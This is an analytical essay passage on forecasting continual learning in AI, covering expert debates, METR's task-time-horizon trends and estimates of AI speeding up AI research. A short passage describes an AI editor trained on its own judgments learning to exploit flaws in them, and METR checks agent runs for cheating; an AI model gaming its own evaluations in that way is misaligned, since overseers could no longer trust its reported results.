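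Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, rejected the comparison because a person working with a language model, unlike a music teacher, can retry a thousand times from the same starting state, supply millions of words of notes, and write software to handle the difficult parts. He was confident that, with enough attempts, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. For the lost improvement in Patel's code, he suggested a comment explaining why it was there, as a human programmer might write. The robot is a weaker reply than the comment, because criterion (c) requires a system that picks up the instrument without an engineer's help. It would count only if the model did the engineering itself, which Mowshowitz also thought possible.

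Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued on Interconnects in August 2025 that Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could easily read. By one estimate, everything he had published on his blog came to about 500,000 tokens, which would have fit into the largest context windows of the time, but he had never tried it. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. Since he doesn't expect language models to learn the way people do, his date is best read as a forecast for criterion (b), improvement over months by any means.

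By February 2026 some users thought they could see this happening. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his earlier projects when he gave it a complex new one. It might find that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier, and plan for it this time. Ball saw this as a kind of on-the-job learning that had needed no breakthrough, since a software engineer picks up such knowledge over weeks or months of work. Mowshowitz predicted that month that skills and context would solve most of the problem and that this would be clear within the year.

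Companies also have reasons to rely on notes instead of updating a model's weights. Mowshowitz pointed out that they replace their models every few months, so a customer who trained lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the process each time or stay one model behind. With a folder of notes, the customer can move it to the new model. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe. Criterion (a), which requires weights to update during use, could be met late or never because companies choose to do without such updates.

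In his best counterargument to Amodei, Patel suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had advanced quickly in programming because a codebase serves as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs had anything like it. Amodei replied that this conceded the main point, because if a model can learn from reading a codebase what takes a new engineer six months to learn, then context can replace on-the-job learning wherever the knowledge is written down. He added that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read.

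Their disagreement then comes down to how much of a job is never written down. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the difficulty, because it would not be worth building a training program for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person can learn each from a few corrections.

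Mowshowitz thinks people forget how much it costs to train a human. Some employees lose their employers money for years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and about four more of residency. Companies invest much less in teaching an AI a particular job, partly because a better model will arrive soon. If progress slowed, investing more would start to make sense.

The evidence partly supports both sides. In Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, agents with their full history in context improved, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Ball's account is one user's impression, and Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Patel's complaint also comes from personal experience, though it has persisted through several generations of models. In November,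 he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but still couldn't be his video editor.

### A gap of degree or of kind

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed with much of Patel's essay and gave a similar median estimate, about 2032, for when AI's effects would become dramatic. But in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he disagreed about what AI was missing. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. He sees two other ways in which AI models fall short.

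One shortfall is self-checking. An AI editor without constant supervision has to judge whether a cut worked. If it also trains on those judgments, it may learn to make cuts that exploit flaws in its judgment, so its judgments have to stay accurate even as it tries to score well on them. The other shortfall is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each experience. The owner of a small video company might comment on a dozen cuts a week, which can teach a good trainee a lot, but a model in training usually needs far more examples. Greenblatt regards both shortfalls as differences of degree, and both were improving.

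He supported this with a rough estimate that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ basic operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon be training models with about 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as well as the best humans with the same amount of computation, companies could build something vastly superhuman almost at once. He concluded that such efficient learning must be hard to achieve or must take more computing power per experience. He expected companies to make up for inefficient learning by creating many practice environments and spreading the cost of each lesson over every copy of a model. AI could become very capable that way while still learning slowly.

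Sutskever thinks something more fundamental is missing. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that current methods would keep improving for a while and then "peter out". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn, because they already have a reliable sense of how well they are doing.

Evolution might explain such feats without any superior learning method. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which implies that much of an animal's ability is built in. He thinks training on internet text gives models a similar head start, as a crude substitute for evolution. Sutskever accepts that evolution helps greatly with vision and movement. But people can also learn programming and advanced mathematics, which our ancestors had no use for, so he infers that humans have better machinery for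 learning. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them publicly, so others can't judge how close he is.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, thinks it much more likely than not that someone will build general AI on algorithms broadly similar to the brain's. He estimates that about 90% of the brain learns from scratch during life, while the rest supplies instincts such as curiosity that direct the learning. An AI built this way would learn throughout its life instead of in a separate training phase. It is unclear how many neuroscientists share his view of the brain. If he is right about how general AI will be built, though, scores for today's models are little help in predicting when it will arrive.

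The need for a new idea doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thought this was the kind of limitation that lasts until somebody finds "a magic trick". His example was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Karpathy has said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, according to Transformer. The date then depends on how often such papers appear. Karpathy recalls two or three upheavals in AI over a career of about 15 years. At that rate, three more would take at least 15 years, but if one such paper appears each year, five would take five years.

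Forecasters had a similar argument about long projects. Patel gave even odds that an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken had expected such an agent by the end of 2026. Patel thought training would be slow because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because there was no huge archive of recorded computer use to learn from. He also noted that even the seemingly simple method behind reasoning models took two years to appear after GPT-4. Mowshowitz answered that those two years included having the idea and deciding to pursue it, and that implementing it took about four months. He also argued that an AI accountant could practice on the separate steps of a tax return, most of which are short and easy to check.

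### Insider knowledge or insider bias?

Douglas and Amodei, who both work for Anthropic, gave two of the earliest dates. Transformer reported that some people online wondered whether the company's researchers knew something that others didn't. They may have, since laboratory staff can use unreleased models and see unpublished experimental results. Amodei's record also gives his forecast some weight. Patel credited him with correctly predicting, three years ahead, that a model would be hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. But Patel had expected such a model to automate much of white-collar work, and it didn't, so people can misjudge an ability's effects even when the ability was forecast correctly.

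Amodei has never described the evidence he mentioned in 2025. In 2026, he said he wouldn't go through all the methods, but gave longer context as one example. He called it an engineering problem, because developers need only train models on longer texts and find enough memory to serve them. Anthropic also benefits when customers and investors believe its models will soon do more. The forecast may still be right, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

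In December 2025, Patel observed that laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments where models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this work would be pointless if models that could learn such skills on the job were close. He quoted Beren Millidge, who had moved toward somewhat later dates after seeing how much laboratories were spending on experts to write questions and example answers.

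One defense of this spending is that it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for using a browser, but not for the many skills specific to a company. Another defense is that the practice will help produce an AI researcher that can solve continual learning. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades, and he notes that an AI researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's slides. His inference is still weaker than he makes it sound, because a company that expected better learning in two years would need competitive products in the meantime.

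Insiders may also generalize from the part of the work they see. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (October 2026) wrote that he had often been surprised to hear top researchers say AI would do their jobs better than they could within a few years. He thought they believed this because they were watching models improve enormously at engineering. He agreed that models would soon be superhuman at running experiments across many chips, but he didn't think this would make them dramatically different in nature.

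Shibhansh Dohare, who works on continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that online commentators tend to mean language models when they talk about AI, while many academics also have robots in mind. The problem looks harder to academics partly because a robot can encounter far more kinds of things than a system that works only with text.

Experts' employers alone are a poor guide to their dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo, who works for a nonprofit, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in November. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that self-accelerating AI research would lead to extreme superintelligence within about three years, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Karpathy and Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI, gave long estimates, although Sutskever's new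 company would benefit if investors believed that its rivals' approach would stall.

### A small survey of safety researchers

The 2026 survey on LessWrong shows that opinions vary widely even within one small community. Its organizers, who were writing a series of posts on continual learning, reported answers from nine people, including staff at the evaluator METR and at Redwood Research, doctoral students and an undergraduate. All the questions were optional, so the number of answers varied by question.

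Seven survey respondents estimated the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Four of six respondents thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. The organizers defined transformative AI as systems that can do, without supervision, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Respondents who expect transformative AI to take longer than three years can consistently hold this view while doubting that continual-learning agents will be widespread within three years.

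One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread agents, but about 65% for working prototypes, even if cost, unreliability or security problems kept them out of wide use. Both estimates reflect the same knowledge and view of progress, so the difference of about 25 points comes entirely from how the milestone is defined.

The survey is weak evidence of expert opinion overall. The organizers called it fairly low-effort and said a better one would include more people and more established experts. They also chose whom to ask, and people who agree to read several drafts about the risks of continual learning may find the topic more important than other researchers do. Even if the seven forecasters were a random sample, the share of all such researchers whose forecasts are below 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The survey is better evidence of disagreement, because a 70-point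 spread among so few people would be surprising if the field had reached a consensus.

### Which disagreements could new data remove?

Lambert and Patel could agree on everything that will happen in the next three years and still give different dates for continual learning. That disagreement would be over definitions, which careful wording can settle but data can't. In December 2025, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought the human level might take "another 5 to 10 years" beyond that. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers have been improving ever since. Douglas and Patel could therefore agree on the facts even if Douglas counts the first working version as a satisfying solution and Patel counts only the human-level one.

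Disagreements over evidence are the easiest to reduce. Laboratories could publish the results that make their staff confident. The paired trials suggested for criterion (c) could also test the dispute over notes by pairing each human trainee with an AI that has fixed weights and good notes, in a job where people write little down. If the AI improved as much as the trainees, Patel would have to give up much of his case against notes. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the trainees kept improving, Lambert would have to explain why better context hadn't helped. Such a trial would cost little by industry standards.

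Models of progress are harder to test. In June 2025 Kokotajlo said that he and Patel barely disagreed about the near future. He thought superhuman programming was roughly as hard as Patel's tax project and expected it by early 2028. Their dates for continual learning differed because Kokotajlo expected automated research to bring forward inventions that would otherwise take until 2032. This prediction could not be tested in 2025 because the acceleration had not yet happened.

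People also disagree strongly about whether the length of task AI can handle will grow faster than exponentially as computing power and methods improve, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The choice of assumption can lead to "vastly different predictions" from the same measurements.

New data change some experts' minds. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote in November that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, after months of watching AI solve mathematical problems. Lambert and Erdil saw the same year's developments and remained doubtful. The most useful data would be results that experts with competing views predict differently. Greenblatt's view implies that each generation of models should need fewer corrections to learn an unfamiliar task and should judge its own work more reliably. If Sutskever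 is right, those gains should level off even while scores on familiar kinds of tasks keep rising. A laboratory could test both predictions by giving successive models the same unfamiliar job and counting the corrections each needed to reach a fixed standard.

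## What does the growth in task length say about the date?

Forecasters have one long series of measurements to use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has estimated time horizons for leading models going back to 2019, and the horizons have grown exponentially. The *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the power of computer chips. Extending the trend to tasks that take a person a year would give a forecast of long-horizon agency. Whether the trend also helps to date lasting memory depends on what METR measures.

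### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt self-contained computer tasks as quickly as they can. Most tasks come with a program that scores the result. When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of two hours and eight hours would give a task length of four hours. If nobody produces a usable time, an expert estimates one.

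AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model should succeed at 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. It should reach 80% only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

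The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult tasks are, based on how long they take people. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that a model with this horizon can work unattended for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and an agent that spent three days on a problem a person could solve in an hour would add nothing to its horizon.

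GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore reflects differences between tasks more than inconsistency on the same task.

METR measures a task's length by timing paid workers who have never seen the project before. For the question of lasting memory, this is the most important feature of the method. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, since an experienced employee who knew the project might need much less time. METR chose such tasks to be fair to both people and AI agents, because neither can draw on earlier conversations or familiarity with the code. The method therefore leaves out most of what an employee learns in six months on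 the job.

### The record since 2019

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025. The time an expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even so, the agents of the time couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR thought they had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

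In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time of task length barely changed for the whole period, at 196 days, but it fell for recent models. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed the difference mainly to the new mix of tasks, which lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. A forecaster who uses the faster rates is therefore relying partly on METR's choice of tasks.

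The enlarged set also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the tasks "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could already do most of them. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of at least 16 hours, an interval from 8.5 to 55, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

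On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

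### From a working week to a working year

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000. The horizon has to grow 50-fold to get from one to the other, and the number of doublings is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. The table applies each of METR's rates from November 2026.

| Doubling time | Models behind it | Months to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
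|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 40 | March 2030 |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 24 | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 20 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 16 to 17 | April 2028 |

All four dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the wait would shrink from 20 months to 16. If each took 10% more, it would grow to 26. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But when only the early part of an S-shaped curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where it will level off. The past trend therefore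 doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today were 20 hours, the wait would lengthen by one doubling, or 3.6 to seven months. Cotra guessed in March that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026. If it were already that long, the wait would shorten by at least 1.3 doublings.

The choice of success rate makes a larger difference. Few employers would hand a year's work to an agent that failed half the time. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model needs another 3.3 doublings to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time. That adds 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one, moving the dates to mid-2029 and early 2032. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort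 the result.

### Do the hours mean the same thing at every length?

On METR's chart, an increase from three minutes to 30 looks as large as an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested in October whether the two increases were comparable. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzes METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

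METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that took people ten times as long was barely harder for AI. To check that the flat stretch wasn't specific to their sample, they fitted their models to some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their models were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used.

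The correction mainly affects AI systems from the period of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new estimates are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result matters for forecasting because it shows that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is can change as tasks get longer, and they see no reason to expect it to stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty again rises little between 100 and 1,000 hours, a modest improvement in the models could extend the horizon across that whole range, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall even while the models keep getting better.

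Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it into human hours. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR may therefore have charted a regular increase in some underlying ability and expressed it in hours that fit only approximately. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. On that view, whether growth looks exponential depends as much on the units as on the progress.

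### The shortage of very long tasks

No task in the 228-task set was longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. When METR compared such estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, it concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A factor of four is a wide margin because it equals two doublings, and the length of tasks AI can complete is supposed to double every few months.

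These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models. The most extreme values in noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated, so some of the tasks recorded as longest are probably shorter than their recorded length. METR's attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A handful of tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. When METR dropped the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model had done very well on a few machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

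Whether such errors affect the date depends on whether they grow with task length. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, all the horizons would double and the growth rate would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, found roughly this. Allowing for uncertain human times in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

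ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time might differ. Where METR estimated times instead, errors could make tasks seem too long. Suppose METR's lengths are accurate for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 40-hour tasks. In going from the first to the second, the models would have advanced by 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, so a reported doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.4. They would also be starting from 20 hours rather than 40. Together, these corrections would move the date when models can do 2,000-hour tasks from 20 months away to 29.

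The November tasks extend the range, but according to Faisal, most of their human times are also estimates. Measuring them would be slow and expensive. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task in the older set, and four attempts at a single 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours of professional work. Several new generations of models would appear before the last person finished. Future points on the chart will therefore probably use estimates of how long people would take.

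### Work that needs judgment

Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train models on, because an automatic test of whether a program runs or a proof is valid can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. This training may partly explain the faster doubling times in METR's data. If so, forecasters should hesitate to apply those doubling times to other kinds of work.

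METR included some tasks of a different kind in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the test designs useful. It also reports that METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", which is hard to reconcile with the staff's view. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar". The ratings improved, but two ratings on a rough scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

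Criterion (c), learning any white-collar job as well as a person does, includes a lot of work that no program can check, such as judging whether a video opens too slowly for a particular audience. To do this work unsupervised, an AI has to check its own work, and Greenblatt thinks AI models aren't good enough at that.

Evidence from ordinary work points the same way. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees assigned than on those in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, while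 the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. The larger numbers come from converting scores on another index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's hours, and are not METR's own measurements. An employee's request may also be impossible to carry out or depend on background knowledge the agent never received, which would make the agent look less capable than it is. But failures caused by missing background knowledge are directly relevant to lasting memory, because a colleague who had been there for six months would have that knowledge.

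If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the dates by five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, but they are a reason to think the dates in the table are too early for real projects, even if they prove accurate for METR's tasks.

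### Do long projects need lasting memory?

Cotra, who works at METR, has argued that month-long projects divide into shorter ones. If so, an AI might be able to complete even a year-long project with little lasting memory.

Several AI agents could share a software project that would take one engineer four weeks. One agent could plan the system and divide it into four parts, each about a week's work, with a written description of what each part must do. Other agents could build the parts, and another could combine them and fix what broke. Each agent would start fresh and read only the plan and the relevant code. The project's memory would be in its files, so no agent would have to remember the first week's work to do the last week's.

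Dividing a project into parts works only if the agent can complete each part reliably. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has an even chance of completing each week-long part. If the chances were independent, it would complete all four parts only 6% of the time, and it would need an 84% success rate on each part to have an even chance of completing them all. Good checking can compensate for a lower success rate. If the agent can recognize a failed part and try it up to three times, its chance of completing each part rises to 87.5%, and its chance of completing all four rises to 59%.

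That calculation is too generous, because an agent's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while a model that treated attempts as independent predicted about 60%. For GPT-5, a third of the tasks near its horizon were impossible however often it tried. If the same is true of the parts of a project, the chance that the agent can do all four is only about 20%. The planning agent would have to notice the impossible part and divide it differently, and doing that well takes judgment.

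METR's definition of a task limits the argument. METR does not count a project as a long task if it divides neatly into separate parts. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Cotra's point is strongest if few month-long projects are of the debugging kind, but nobody has published a survey of how real projects divide. Even in debugging, a log of past attempts might be enough if it included the details necessary for later repairs.

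A longer horizon is poor evidence of lasting memory, because a model can finish one project and forget everything before the next. The small video company from the first section might need one video a week for six months. METR would count this as 26 short tasks, and an assistant with a 2,000-hour horizon could do all 26 and still make the same mistakes in the last week as in the first.

### Is there a curve for continual learning?

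Christian Henning, a machine learning researcher who has worked on continual learning, objects that the field has no curve to extrapolate. Forecasters of task length have a starting value and a growth rate, with a rough margin of error for each. For continual learning, the longest comparison available in 2025 was between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models a score of zero for long-term memory storage. A forecaster who starts from zero can't use a growth rate to predict the year of success.

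The reply is that memory benchmarks now exist, including Continual Learning Bench and *Continual Learning Exam*. This answers part of the objection, since researchers can now measure whether systems improve with experience. But finding a trend also requires running the same test on many generations of models. METR got years of data at once by testing older models in 2025. Memory researchers could do the same, but this gets harder as companies withdraw their models. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

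The best score on Continual Learning Bench is about 25%, which can double only twice before it reaches the maximum, so scores also can't follow an exponential trend like METR's for long. An S-shaped curve would fit better, but early scores are a poor guide to where such a curve will level off.

A scale tied to human learning would avoid the ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as one example of a general procedure in which researchers estimate how hard each task is for AI, relate that difficulty to an outside measure, and find the value at which a system has an even chance of success. METR uses the time a person needs to do a task. For lasting learning, the measure could instead be the time a new employee needs to learn a task, so a system might have a "learning horizon" of three days or three weeks. Researchers would have to train people in a range of real jobs, record how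 long they took to learn, and then give AI systems the same instruction.

Even a good curve of this kind might miss the event a forecaster cares about. The systems on both existing benchmarks have fixed weights, so their scores could give a useful trend for criterion (b) but not for criterion (a). If a laboratory found a reliable way to update weights during use, the first sign on the chart might be a single point far above the trend line.

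## Could AI that does AI research bring the date forward?

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that research will continue much as it has. If AI does a growing share of the research, laboratories may solve a problem in two or three years that would have taken six at the old pace. Kokotajlo used this argument against Patel in June 2025. Patel expected continual learning in 2032, about seven years away, and Kokotajlo expected it by the end of 2028, about three and a half years away. If both thought it required the same amount of research, Kokotajlo expected that research to go about twice as fast on average as Patel did.

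### Six years of research at different speeds

Suppose continual learning needs six more years of research at the old pace. If AI doubles the speed of all that research and the speed then stays constant, the work takes 6 ÷ 2 = 3 years.

Now suppose the speed starts at double and doubles again each year, because better AI makes the research faster still. After *t* years the speed is 2 × 2^*t*, and the research done by year *T* is

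2 × (2^*T* − 1) ÷ 0.693

This reaches six when *T* is about 1.6. Researchers do 2.9 years' worth of work in the first year. By then they are working four times as fast as they used to, and they finish the remaining 3.1 years' worth in seven and a half months.

Some of the work may not speed up at all. If AI doubles the speed of only half of six years' work, that half takes one and a half years and the other half still takes three, for a total of 4.5. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below three years. Thomas Kwa's LessWrong post on Anthropic's researchers relies on the same limit: if half the work is a strict bottleneck, speeding up the rest can at most double the output.

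| Assumption | Years needed | Finished, starting in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 | December 2032 |
| Constant double speed | 3 | December 2029 |
| Double speed, doubling again each year | 1.6 | July 2028 |
| Double speed for half the work only | 4.5 | Mid-2031 |

Testing will probably stay slow in continual learning research, even if AI speeds up the rest. To show that an assistant improves over six months on the job, somebody has to employ it for six months. If a method needed four such trials, one after another, they would take two years however quickly AI designed them. Laboratories could replace some trials with faster simulations, but the simulated clients would have to behave enough like real ones for the lessons to carry over.

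### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence that research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The six-year problem would take 4.6 years at a constant 1.3 times the earlier speed, or two years at 3 times.

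The estimate rests partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

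The case that AI progress is accelerating depends largely on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which alone would cut six years to about three and a half.

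Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis would be the most useful part for anyone choosing between 3 and 4.5 years in the example above.

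METR's estimate makes Kokotajlo's 2025 date look less extreme if it also applies to continual learning. If research on this problem had gone twice as fast since October 2025, researchers would have completed about 2.4 of Patel's seven years of work by the end of October 2026. They could finish the rest by the end of 2028 at slightly more than twice the old pace. But METR's public estimate is for well-specified tasks, and it doesn't show that research on lasting memory has sped up as much.

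### From double the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress by researchers with thousands of AI agents implies a much larger gain in their work, because their work is only one of the things that drive progress.

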